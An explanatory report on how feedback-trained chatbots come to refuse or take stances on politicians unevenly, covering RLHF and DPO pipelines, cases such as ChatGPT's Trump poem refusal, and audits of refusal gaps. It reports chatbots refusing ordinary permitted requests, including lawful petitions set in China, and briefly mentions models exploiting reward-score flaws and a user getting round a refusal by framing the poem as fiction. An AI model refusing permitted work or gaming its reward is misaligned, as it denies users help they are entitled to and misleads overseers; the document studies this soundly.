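# Political generalisation in chatbots trained on human feedback: what the evidence shows about refusals and stances that go beyond the feedback data

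## How feedback training works, and what going beyond the feedback would mean

To build a chatbot, a company first trains a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjusts it, partly using people's judgements about its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Users have noticed that the result can be politically uneven. A chatbot may refuse a request about one politician and grant the same request about another, as when ChatGPT declined to write a poem admiring Donald Trump but wrote one for Joe Biden. Changing the subject or lecturing the user instead of fulfilling the request also counts as a refusal. A chatbot may also answer an unrelated question differently once the user's likely politics are clear.

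Political generalisation is politically patterned behaviour that appears on topics, persons or users absent from the data used to adjust the chatbot. Unequal treatment of two politicians is not enough to show it, because someone may have trained the chatbot to treat them that way. A pattern that does extend beyond the data may also come from something other than the reward model, the scoring component in the best-known training method. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some knowledge of what happens in training and who does it.

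### From base model to tuned chatbot

The first stage produces a base model, which only continues text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI give an example in which their base model GPT-3 was asked, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog. It produced three more requests for stories, a plausible continuation for a page of writing exercises. The researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, using a training method that has the parts most later methods share.

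OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate. For about 33,000 prompts, they instead ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yields a lot of data.

The comparisons were then used to train a second network, the reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the answer's score. Training adjusts the model so that the answers raters preferred score higher than the ones they ranked below. A gap of zero between two scores predicts that a rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and a gap of one predicts that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. Because the comparisons are only between answers to the same prompt, they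 do not fix how scores on different prompts relate. This is a problem when comparing the score of a poem about one politician with the score of a poem about another.

In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this step, with no human labels. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the version that had only imitated example answers. Without such a penalty, models often start producing nonsense that scores highly, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

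Feedback training extrapolates by design, because its last step adjusts the chatbot using scores for answers that no rater has read.

### Tuning without reinforcement learning

Many chatbots that people loosely call RLHF models skipped that last step. The usual replacement is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. For each pair, it raises the probability of the answer that raters preferred and lowers the probability of the other, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the chatbot currently has in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model, because a formula links any reward to the chatbot that would best satisfy it, so one can fit the chatbot directly and treat the reward as implicit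 in it. It also needs no fresh answers during training.

DPO is attractive mostly for practical reasons. RLHF involves several networks at once and can be unstable, while DPO is close to ordinary supervised training. Meta tried PPO for its Llama 3 models and found that DPO took less computing power and performed better, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Tam (2026) points out in *The Neutral Mask* that Llama 3.1's post-training involved no reinforcement learning.

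It did involve a reward model, though. Meta trained one on human comparisons and used it to choose example answers. For each prompt, the current chatbot wrote between 10 and 30 candidates, and the next version learned to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. Meta also used reward scores to decide which training examples counted as high quality. It repeated the cycle six times. If that reward model had a political tilt, the tilt could have reached the chatbot through the examples, even without reinforcement learning. Only a pipeline that uses just DPO and human-written examples, with no scoring model to select or filter them, rules out a separate reward model as the source.

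Reinforcement learning has since come back in another form. Tam describes a version that replaces human ratings with outcomes a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers now combine the methods freely. The Tülu 3 pipeline, for instance, trains a model on example answers, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes. The label "RLHF" is therefore not much of a guide to how a chatbot's refusals came about.

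### Where a political pattern could come from

Every stage can leave a mark on how a chatbot handles politicians. Roughly in the order in which they act, the candidates are these.

- The pretraining text already ties some names to anger and others to dull committee work. Casper and colleagues argue that biases from web text can persist through tuning, partly because the base model is where tuning starts and partly because the penalty in RLHF keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.
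- Example answers show the chatbot what to do, and people write only some of them. Most of the training data for Llama 3 came from models, which could pass on habits of their own. Meta's staff also looked for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and rebalanced how often they occurred. A choice like that could shift refusals without anyone thinking about politics.
- Raters have preferences, and companies select raters. OpenAI screened its contractors partly on whether they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, and it counted political texts among the sensitive ones. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, and most comparisons had a single rater.
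- Written guidelines tell raters what to reward. Guidelines that OpenAI published in February 2023, as Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’*, had a section on "culture war" topics that listed abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. The chatbot was free to supply an argument for using more fossil fuels.
- The reward model extrapolates from the comparisons in its own way. Many different scoring rules fit the same set of comparisons, and Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model can settle on a bad one even when every label is correct. It may latch on to some feature that merely tended to accompany the raters' choices.
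- Optimisation adds errors of its own. A chatbot under pressure to score well will find whatever flaws the scores have. Even with flawless scores, it can pick up a habit that went along with high reward in training and fails elsewhere.
- Filters and system prompts come last. A company can run a separate program that blocks certain answers, or place hidden instructions ahead of every conversation. Neither changes the model or draws on its feedback data, but to a user a blocked answer can look just like a learned refusal.

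These sources can also work in a chain. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. For example, when asked about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions led to this. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, so raters may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to do the same. If they are right, the reward model passed on a pattern that was already in the raters' choices. To show that a reward model is the source of a political pattern, one would have to show that its scores favour the pattern where the raters' own choices do not.

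### Three grades of "beyond the feedback data"

Feedback data means the example answers, comparisons and ratings used in tuning, together with the written instructions for whoever produced them. Tuning is meant to make the model generalise beyond this material. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that the company cannot foresee every input, so it outlines a few categories for its reviewers and relies on the models to "generalize from this reviewer feedback". InstructGPT wrote a story about a frog in French, although more than 96 per cent of its data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues also saw a risk that a model trained to refuse some requests might over-generalise and refuse innocuous ones.

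The phrase "beyond the feedback data" can then stand for claims of very different strength:

- No rule: nobody wrote an instruction that names this politician or topic.
- No example: in addition, no prompt, example answer or comparison in the data dealt with this politician or topic.
- No politics: the data held no political content of any kind.

In an invented example, a company tells its raters to mark down insulting answers, and its instructions mention no politician. People mostly discuss Senator Hallam in insults, and she insults them back. People don't discuss Senator Tilley this way. After tuning, the chatbot will write a limerick about Tilley but will decline to write one about Hallam.

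At the no-rule grade, the data contain a few dozen requests about Hallam. The chatbot's early answers to them contained insults, as web text about her does, and raters preferred its occasional polite refusals. The chatbot learned from these comparisons to refuse requests about Hallam, although nobody intended that policy, and it has only extended the policy from those few dozen requests to all others about her. It is doubtful whether this counts as political generalisation, because Hallam was in the data.

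In the no-example grade, a search of the feedback data for Hallam finds nothing. The data contains requests about other politicians whom people talk about in insults, and raters marked down insulting answers to those requests. The chatbot has apparently generalised from these ratings to Hallam because she resembles the other politicians in the text it was trained on before tuning. This goes beyond the data, but how far depends on what the search was for. The data may lack her name but include her slogan, her party, or a bill that everyone associates with her. Because "covered" has no natural boundary, a researcher who claims this grade should say what they counted as covered.

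Now suppose the company's data consists of customer emails, recipes and computer code. Raters marked down rude replies to customers, and no politician or public issue appears anywhere in the data. If tuning on this data produces a chatbot that refuses the Hallam limerick and writes the Tilley one, the pattern meets the no-politics grade. The chatbot would have learned a general aversion to insults from the feedback, and the link between Hallam and insults must have come from the pretraining text. This would be the most striking of the three results and the hardest to blame on biased raters, since none of them judged anything political.

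No one has shown that the reward model is responsible in any of these versions. A chatbot trained with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, could in principle do the same thing at every grade. All of the versions also assume that there is no filter listing Hallam's name between the chatbot and the user.

### Why outsiders cannot check commercial chatbots

Assigning a grade requires searching the feedback data, which outsiders cannot do for the chatbots that most people use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, including whether a company discloses the instructions it gives to data workers. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 the year before, though many of the indicators had also changed. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and no company adequately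 disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests that people run on its models. An auditor who writes a new question about a politician therefore cannot tell whether the company trained on something very similar.

Companies publish their written rules more readily than other parts of feedback training, but what they publish is incomplete. In a 2023 post, OpenAI released "a portion" of its guidelines, which told reviewers not to favour any political group. It described any biases that emerged anyway as "bugs, not features". If that account is accurate, it supports the no-rule grade but nothing stronger. In the same post, OpenAI promised reviewers clearer instructions on "controversial figures and themes", so a behaviour that no rule covered in January 2023 may have been covered by the summer. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* announced a public document of intended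 behaviour that was to serve as guidelines for people working on RLHF. The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), states that the public version may omit details and that the company's live models do not yet fully follow it.

Anyone can download Llama 3.1, an open model, but Meta describes the human comparisons used to train it only by broad category. General English makes up 82 per cent, and the rest is split between coding, other languages, and reasoning and tools. Politics is not a separate category, so readers cannot tell how many comparisons, if any, dealt with politicians. Casper and colleagues list what developers should disclose about RLHF, including how they selected and trained their raters and how they chose the examples to rate, but the list does not include the comparisons themselves. A company could disclose everything on the list, and an outsider would still be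 unable to search the comparisons for Hallam.

Researchers can get around this by tuning a model themselves on data they have written or can read in full. They can then search the data and say which grade a behaviour meets. Their findings apply to their own model and data, and extending them to ChatGPT requires further argument.

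## Reported cases of unequal treatment of politicians

Most complaints about uneven refusals start when a user dislikes a commercial chatbot's response and posts a screenshot of it. These reports are weak evidence of political generalisation because they include no feedback data to search and often show only one attempt per politician. They did start the public argument, though, and the most famous one was among the complaints that apparently prompted OpenAI to publish some of its instructions to raters.

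### The poem about Donald Trump

On 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, a Twitter user posted its replies to requests for poems about the positive attributes of Donald Trump and of Joe Biden, then the president. ChatGPT declined to write the Trump poem. USA Today's report, *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), quotes it as refusing content that is "partisan, biased or political in nature". It did write the Biden poem, which described "a leader with a heart so true". The tweet had 29 million views within days. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, called the matter a serious concern.

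Two days later, Semafor published *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* (2023), which drew on people who worked at OpenAI. Since the release, researchers there had noticed a category of replies they called "refusals", in which ChatGPT declined questions it should have answered. They could not explain why it refused some questions about Trump. The reporter also heard that OpenAI had never created any training or rule specifically to avoid discussing him.

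That last claim rests on sources whom Semafor did not name, and OpenAI's staff had an interest in making it. Even if true, it means only that nobody intended the refusal, which is the weakest of the three grades of going beyond the feedback data. Raters may still have judged answers about Trump, and it would be surprising if they never had, given how much people write about him.

Semafor offered one possible explanation. Raters would have marked down incendiary answers on any subject, which may have taught ChatGPT to avoid them. Trump's name may then have triggered this habit because the internet is full of vitriol about him, even though the ratings were unrelated to him. Semafor didn't make clear whether this explanation came from OpenAI's staff or from the reporter.

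This explanation has a gap. A poem about someone's good qualities is not incendiary, so a chatbot that had only learned to avoid insults could have written it. The ratings would have to have taught ChatGPT to avoid subjects that attract insults, whatever the answer itself would contain. That could happen if the reward model gave refusals high scores whenever a prompt resembled earlier ones that had led to trouble. But then ChatGPT should also have refused to praise Democrats who attract similar abuse, and it should have praised little-known Republicans. Semafor did not report testing either prediction. The Peak's *Not even ChatGPT can escape American politics* mentions a different right-wing politician whom ChatGPT would not write about because it could not discuss controversial figures. This refusal fits the explanation, but it fits a bias against the right equally well.

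Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator, took the opposite view. He had collected half a dozen replies that he considered left-leaning. He thought the disclaimers in them looked "hard coded" by OpenAI's engineers, and he suspected deliberate bias. The replies he saw could not rule this out, but a user's report on OpenAI's developer forum counts against the simplest version, a filter that blocks praise of Trump by name. In a thread named after the USA Today article, *Is ChatGPT ‘woke’?* (2023), the user described getting the same refusal and then pointing out that a poem is fiction, after which ChatGPT offered a poem in praise of Trump. Such a filter should have blocked that poem too. The report is still consistent with deliberate training or a more sophisticated filter.

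Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that same day, saying the company was working to make the default settings more neutral and to let users adjust the chatbot to their own preferences. He added that this was "harder than it sounds". The Peak also quotes him as admitting that ChatGPT had "shortcomings around bias", but he did not say which part of the process had caused them.

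In mid-April 2023, after the refusal had been in the news, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that ChatGPT still wrote a poem about Biden and still refused to write one about Trump. Their prompt was plainer than the one in the tweet and didn't mention positive attributes, which suggests that the refusal had more to do with Trump as a subject than with praising him. When they tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem, as they report in Brookings' *The politics of AI*.

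### What OpenAI told its raters

OpenAI published its explanation on 16 February 2023, in the post on how AI systems should behave. It accepted that many of the complaints about political bias were valid and that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have granted. The post also describes OpenAI's guidance for raters, some of it specific, such as an instruction not to complete requests for illegal content, and some much looser, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics".

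OpenAI released a document with the post, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches initiative to improve ChatGPT after it went rogue* (2023) describes as three pages long. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces part of its list of inappropriate content, which includes hate speech, harassment and "content attempting to influence the political process". On "culture war" topics, OpenAI wanted the chatbot to describe the viewpoints of people and movements, and to break loaded questions into simpler factual ones. The chatbot should not affiliate with one side, such as a political party, or judge one group as good or bad. If a user asked for an argument for a position, it should generally write one, unless the position was inflammatory or dangerous. OpenAI defined that exception narrowly, as promoting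 ideas or crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide or slavery.

A conscientious rater could have used these rules to justify either writing the Trump poem or refusing to. Praise for a politician might count as siding with a party or trying to influence the political process, in which case a refusal deserved a high rating. Or it might be like an argument that a user had asked for, in which case ChatGPT should have written it. But the rules do not justify treating Trump and Biden differently. If ChatGPT refused the Trump poem because of the ban on taking sides, it should have refused the Biden poem too.

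The refusal and the unevenness may therefore have separate causes. A general reluctance to praise politicians could have come directly from the guidelines, with little or no generalisation beyond them. The published guidelines do not explain the difference between the two men. Raters may have applied the guidelines more strictly to Trump, or they may have been consistent and the reward model or the chatbot extended their choices unevenly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the ratings, which OpenAI did not release.

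ChatGPT's refusal to argue for using more fossil fuels is less famous but harder to reconcile with the guidelines. The Verge lists it among the replies that right-wing outlets objected to. Under the guidelines, the chatbot should grant that request "without qualifiers", so the refusal seems to have gone against the written feedback, if OpenAI had already written that line when the refusal occurred.

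The dates make this uncertain. The document is dated July 2022, which Boucher (2023), a blogger responding to OpenAI's post, thought odd because the public could not use ChatGPT until November. Kopytoff reported that OpenAI had updated the guidelines in December, using what it learned from the launch. The fossil-fuel passage begins with the statement that "a user asked for" the argument, so OpenAI may have added it after a complaint, to correct a refusal that had already happened. The guidelines that OpenAI did not publish could also have included a rule about politicians, although Semafor's sources denied that any rule singled out Trump.

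### The estate tax in verse

An earlier experiment shows that ChatGPT could apply a rule against taking sides inconsistently. In December 2022, a writer at the Harvard Library Innovation Lab asked it how it felt about the estate tax, which the United States levies on large inheritances. ChatGPT replied that, as an artificial intelligence, it had no personal opinion. The writer then asked for a poem about the estate tax, and ChatGPT wrote five stanzas that ended by calling on the wealthy to "pay their fair share".

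The writer also asked for poems about many other subjects. ChatGPT wrote hostile verses about J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving FBI director, and admiring ones about Malcolm X. It praised China's leadership but described its government as a tyranny, and did the reverse for the United States, even though "leadership" and "government" mean nearly the same thing.

The Harvard Library Innovation Lab guessed that ChatGPT refused to give an opinion because of a filter on its output. OpenAI's later account suggests another possibility. If raters rewarded neutrality mainly in answers to direct questions, ChatGPT could have learned to disclaim opinions when asked for one but failed to generalise that neutrality to verse. The poem's stance would then need a separate explanation, such as pretraining text or the poetic form. The Lab points out that poems tend to take positions and may more often be odes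 than critiques, so a poem about the estate tax may favour it for that reason. The result shows that ChatGPT would take a stance in verse that it disclaimed in prose, but without a poem about, say, tax cuts for comparison, it does not show a consistent lean to the left.

Some of the verdicts changed when the writer regenerated the poems. ChatGPT condemned athlete's foot every time but Hoover only about half the time. The post does not report how often the estate tax poem was favourable.

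### The posts about JD Vance and Gavin Newsom

People were still making this kind of complaint in 2026, when ChatGPT ran on very different models. On 12 September 2026 Erica Knight, a publicist and media adviser to the FBI director Kash Patel, posted on X about two requests she had made to ChatGPT. She first asked it to improve a promotional post she had written about Vice President JD Vance. ChatGPT offered to turn it into a neutral, sourced post about his record, but declined to strengthen a political endorsement or assess his suitability for president. She then submitted a promotional post about Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, and ChatGPT rewrote it in a version that called him "smart, sharp, and willing to fight for his convictions" and a formidable candidate for 2028.

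*Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance*, an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, presents the two replies as evidence that ChatGPT is innately biased against Republicans. It prints both replies but neither of the posts that Knight submitted, so readers cannot tell whether the posts were a matched pair, meaning two prompts identical except for the politician. If they were not, ChatGPT could have reacted to some other difference in the text. For example, the Vance post may have urged people to vote for him, while the Newsom post only described Newsom. The refusal's mention of suitability for president would fit that explanation, but the Newsom rewrite also discusses a run for president, so the two posts may have been similar. The article reports no reply from OpenAI and no attempt to repeat the test under controlled conditions.

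Even if the posts did match, OpenAI's written rules would again leave room for either reply. By 2025 they permitted content that supports or criticises a specific politician, as long as it was not targeted manipulation, according to *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow such rules. Under that rule ChatGPT should have improved both posts. But OpenAI also has usage policies, which govern what customers may do with its products and are separate from any training. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) reproduces a warning that its researchers received from OpenAI while generating speeches. OpenAI gave their organisation three days to stop using the service in ways that broke its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying. A chatbot that followed these restrictions strictly might refuse to polish either endorsement, so neither rule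 favours Newsom.

Knight's example is weaker evidence than the Trump poem, because the wording of the poem request is public and other people got the same result months later. In both cases, ChatGPT justified its refusal with a general principle that it did not apply to the Democrat. If a proper test confirmed the Vance result, it would show that ChatGPT's behaviour was politically uneven, but not whether anything in OpenAI's feedback data had taught it that behaviour.

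### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot of a chatbot's answer does not show the system prompt, which can contain instructions about politics. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reproduces a passage from Anthropic's system prompt for its model Claude Opus 4.7. The passage directs the model to be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics and to add opposing perspectives to certain kinds of content. Someone who saw only the resulting answer could easily attribute its caution to human feedback.

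ChatGPT may also draw on what it remembers about the user. Researchers at Princeton University had people ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts, with its memory on and off. The answers differed slightly more between the two settings than chance would explain, and any lean was towards the user's own party, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). If memory affects refusals in the same way, it probably doesn't explain why a Republican publicist had trouble with Vance. Even so, two people who type identical words may not be running the same test, because ChatGPT may remember different things about them.

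The wording of a request can make a chatbot's reply misleading even when the whole request is visible. In their 2023 tests, the Brookings researchers had ChatGPT answer political claims with only "Support" or "Not support", and put each claim in both a positive and a negative form. ChatGPT answered "Not support" both to the claim that a universal basic income would be good policy and to the claim that it would be bad policy, so a screenshot of either reply alone would have looked like a firm opinion.

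Companies also change their products without notice, so an attempt to reproduce a result may fail only because it came too late. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. When asked about fraud in the 2020 election, it at first cited official findings that fraud had not changed the outcome. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reports that a day later it answered the same question by refusing to comment on past elections. It was unclear whether officials had altered the settings. The change came so quickly that a new instruction or filter seems more likely than a retrained model. The Trump refusal that disappeared between mid-April and early May 2023 has more possible explanations, since OpenAI had weeks to retrain ChatGPT, adjust a filter or edit a hidden prompt.

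Chance can also produce apparent bias. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a request that is refused once may succeed on the next attempt. If a chatbot refuses one in ten requests to praise a politician, regardless of party, a user who makes one request about a Republican and one about a Democrat will be refused only for the Republican 9 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.9), and only for the Democrat equally often. If a thousand people try this, about 90 will have a screenshot of apparent bias against Republicans and another 90 will have one of apparent bias against Democrats. Repeating a request a few times does not rule out chance, because a chatbot that is equally likely to give either of two answers will still give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time.

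Chance alone is unlikely to explain the Trump poem, because the Brookings researchers found the same difference ten weeks after the tweet. Chance could still explain the Vance post, because The Western Journal describes only one attempt.

Selective posting makes the problem worse, because people who receive equal treatment have little reason to post about it. In a reply to Knight's post, one user complained that ChatGPT had refused to give him a Bible verse for hard times but gave him several examples from the Quran. Such replies show that others had similar complaints, but there is no record of how many people made the same requests and got both. By contrast, the Princeton researchers counted the answers they collected in the week after the 2026 midterm elections. They had ChatGPT users name a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and ask whom they should have voted for. According to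 CITP Blog, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those favoured Democrats. At that rate, getting a screenshot of such an answer would have taken about 18 attempts on average, and the screenshot would not have shown the unsuccessful ones.

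## Audits of deployed chatbots with matched questions

An audit avoids most of the problems with using screenshots as evidence. The auditor chooses the questions in advance, asks them all under the same settings and counts every answer, including the unremarkable ones that people wouldn't post. The auditor doesn't need access to the company's training data. A good audit can show that a chatbot treats two political sides differently, and roughly by how much.

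### How to measure a refusal gap

The auditor begins by writing matched pairs, such as two requests for a birthday toast that are identical except for the politician's name. The set needs many tasks and many politicians, because 200 pairs that all compare Donald Trump with Joe Biden would reveal little about other Republicans and Democrats. The politicians in a pair may also differ in more than party. If one is on trial, the chatbot may be reacting to the trial. Auditors can pair politicians of similar rank and notoriety, or invent politicians and specify only their party. Inventing them removes differences such as the trial, but it also removes the associations from web text that may be causing the refusals.

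The auditor then sends each prompt several times, always in a new conversation. Memory should be off, because who the user seems to be can also change the answer. Repeats show how consistently the chatbot responds to one prompt, but not how it responds to others. An auditor who tests each of 200 pairs five times therefore still has a sample of 200 pairs, and analysing it as 1,000 would overstate how certain the result is. A simple remedy is to count a prompt as refused if most attempts at it were refused.

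Someone then has to label the answers. Searching for "I'm sorry" can miss refusals that take the form of a lecture or a change of subject. It helps if the labellers don't know which side a request was about. For refusals, the auditor can usually hide this by blanking out the names. Stance is harder to label blind, because the arguments in an answer tend to reveal the side.

The refusal gap is the difference between the two sides' refusal rates. In an invented audit of 200 pairs, the labels come out like this:

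| | Chatbot answers for side B | Chatbot refuses for side B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers for side A | 162 | 6 |
| Chatbot refuses for side A | 20 | 12 |

The chatbot refused 32 of the 200 requests about side A (16 per cent) and 18 of the 200 about side B (9 per cent), a refusal gap of 7 percentage points. The 174 pairs in which it treated both sides alike add nothing to the gap, so all the evidence is in the other 26. If the chatbot had no tendency to refuse one side more than the other, those 26 would split roughly evenly, but it refused only the side A request in 20 of them and only the side B request in 6.

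McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split is. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, so (20 − 6)² / 26 gives a chi-square of about 7.5, without a continuity correction. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about six times in a thousand. The size of the gap is less certain, since these counts are compatible with anything from about 2 to 12 points.

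Two refusal rates are not enough to run this test. Suppose the chatbot had refused only side A in 90 pairs and only side B in 76. The gap would still be 7 points, but the chi-square would be about 1.2, which is ordinary for a chatbot that refuses erratically and has no lean. Opposite gaps on different kinds of task can also cancel out. A chatbot that won't praise Republicans and won't joke about Democrats might have an overall gap of zero, so auditors should also report the gap for each kind of task.

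### Requests about China and about other places

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study of refusals to this method, but it compares places instead of parties. To separate a general tendency to refuse from a specifically political one, it tested four models developed in the United States, four developed in China and two small models that anyone can download.

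They first compared the two countries' models on 58 harmful political requests and 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The Chinese models refused more than the American ones, and this gap was about 18 percentage points larger on the political requests. However, about a quarter of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least that large. The 18-point difference also disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, so comparing whole groups of models was largely inconclusive.

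Comparing each model with itself gave much clearer results. The researchers wrote 216 requests from ordinary citizens for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. A third were set in China, a third in a foreign democracy and a third in an invented place, and matching requests differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set abroad and 28 per cent of those set in invented places. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, offered a practical framework when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

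Neither general caution about politics nor a reluctance to discuss real places can explain the 62-point gap in refusal rates between China and abroad. General caution would have produced similar rates everywhere, and the model refused questions about invented places about as often as questions about the foreign democracy.

The requests also varied in whether they only expressed an opinion or would help to organise people. The Chinese models refused 33 per cent of the opinion requests and 60 per cent of the organising requests. Even when the requests supported the government, the rates were 24 and 54 per cent. Criticising the government had a smaller effect, raising refusals by about 15 points. Organising something with no political content raised them by only 8 points, so the models were not just avoiding all requests to organise people.

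The developers may have intended much of this. Chinese regulation, according to Liu and colleagues, requires chatbot providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. To comply, a developer might write a rule against helping with protests in Shanghai, and a refusal that follows such a rule is not political generalisation. The regulation less obviously covers rallies in favour of the government, although "social stability" could be read that broadly. The models also refused 42 per cent of the requests that involved criticising a government but not organising anyone. Three of the four models could distinguish these requests from mobilisation. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, they correctly identified them as involving no mobilisation 95 per cent of the time.

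The American models refused 23 per cent of the requests set in China and practically none of the others. An American company has no obvious reason to train its chatbot to refuse help with lawful petitions in Beijing but provide it in Atlanta. The models may have learned to protect users' safety in general and applied this to China because their training text described so many arrests there. Organising raised their refusals by about 22 points when the activity opposed the government and by only 7 when it supported it, which would fit this explanation. If no developer wrote a rule or an example about Chinese protests, this would be political generalisation in the full sense. But only the companies could confirm that, and the test does not exclude a rule about authoritarian countries.

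The measurements have some weaknesses. The main analysis used only one answer from each model to each request. Two AI systems labelled the refusals, although their labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480 answers. The researchers also counted blocks by a company's platform as refusals, so some of the Chinese refusals may have come from a filter outside the model. Filters are a less likely explanation for the two downloadable models, which also refused more often when the setting was China (37 per cent against 22).

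The gap in refusals between China and abroad was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. This was partly because the Chinese models more often deflected requests in Chinese without refusing outright, for example by giving a heavily qualified reply. Deflections made up 23 per cent of their answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English.

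A much smaller example comes from *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026), which used a public dataset of chatbot answers that Cen and other colleagues had collected almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompt asked chatbots to forecast how voters would answer an exit-poll question about whether they viewed a candidate favourably, and only the candidate's name changed. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, declined to make the forecast for Kamala Harris but made it for Donald Trump.

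Parikh and colleagues suspect that the refusals they saw were deliberate safeguards against misleading election predictions. That would explain a refusal for Harris, but such a safeguard should have covered Trump too. When it refused, Claude 3 Haiku objected to speculating about "hypothetical" questions. Harris became the candidate months after Anthropic released the model, so it may have treated a question about her as more hypothetical than one about Trump. This is a guess, and the researchers report no refusal rates that would help test it. Either way, the case doesn't fit the idea that chatbots refuse whenever Trump's name comes up.

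### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, and both had good reasons to want favourable results. President Trump had signed an executive order requiring chatbots to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Both companies have also become involved in elections. The New York Times calculated that they had spent $55.7 million on the 2026 campaigns, supporting candidates in both parties' primaries, according to *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444.

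OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: a neutral one, a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. A grader scores each answer between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more bias, and looks for five things:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
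- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI reports that its models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderately biased on charged ones. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent better than the older GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Refusals were rare. The models were less objective on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

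This last result may reflect a political asymmetry in the models, or it may come from the questions, which are not matched pairs. On immigration, one mildly slanted question asks about conservatives' motives for opposing immigrants from the southern border, while its counterpart asks about a policy, specifically the biggest costs of an open border. If the charged liberal questions were more provocative than the conservative ones, an even-handed chatbot could produce the same result.

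Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test closer to the matched design, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair ask for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story, but take opposing political sides. The main score, even-handedness, depends on whether both answers are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. A chatbot that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

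Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness and Grok 4 scored 96. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 89, and Meta's Llama 4 got 66. Llama 4 also refused most often, but only 9 per cent of the time, so much of its unevenness must have come from answers of unequal quality, which a count of refusals alone would have missed.

These figures don't measure the refusal gap, meaning how much more often a model refuses one side than the other. Anthropic's refusal rate pools both sides, so a rate of 5 per cent could mean 5 per cent for each side or 10 per cent for one and none for the other. The even-handedness score drops when a model refuses only one side, but by the same amount whichever side it refuses. A score of 94 per cent could therefore reflect either a small, consistent lean or scattered lapses in both directions.

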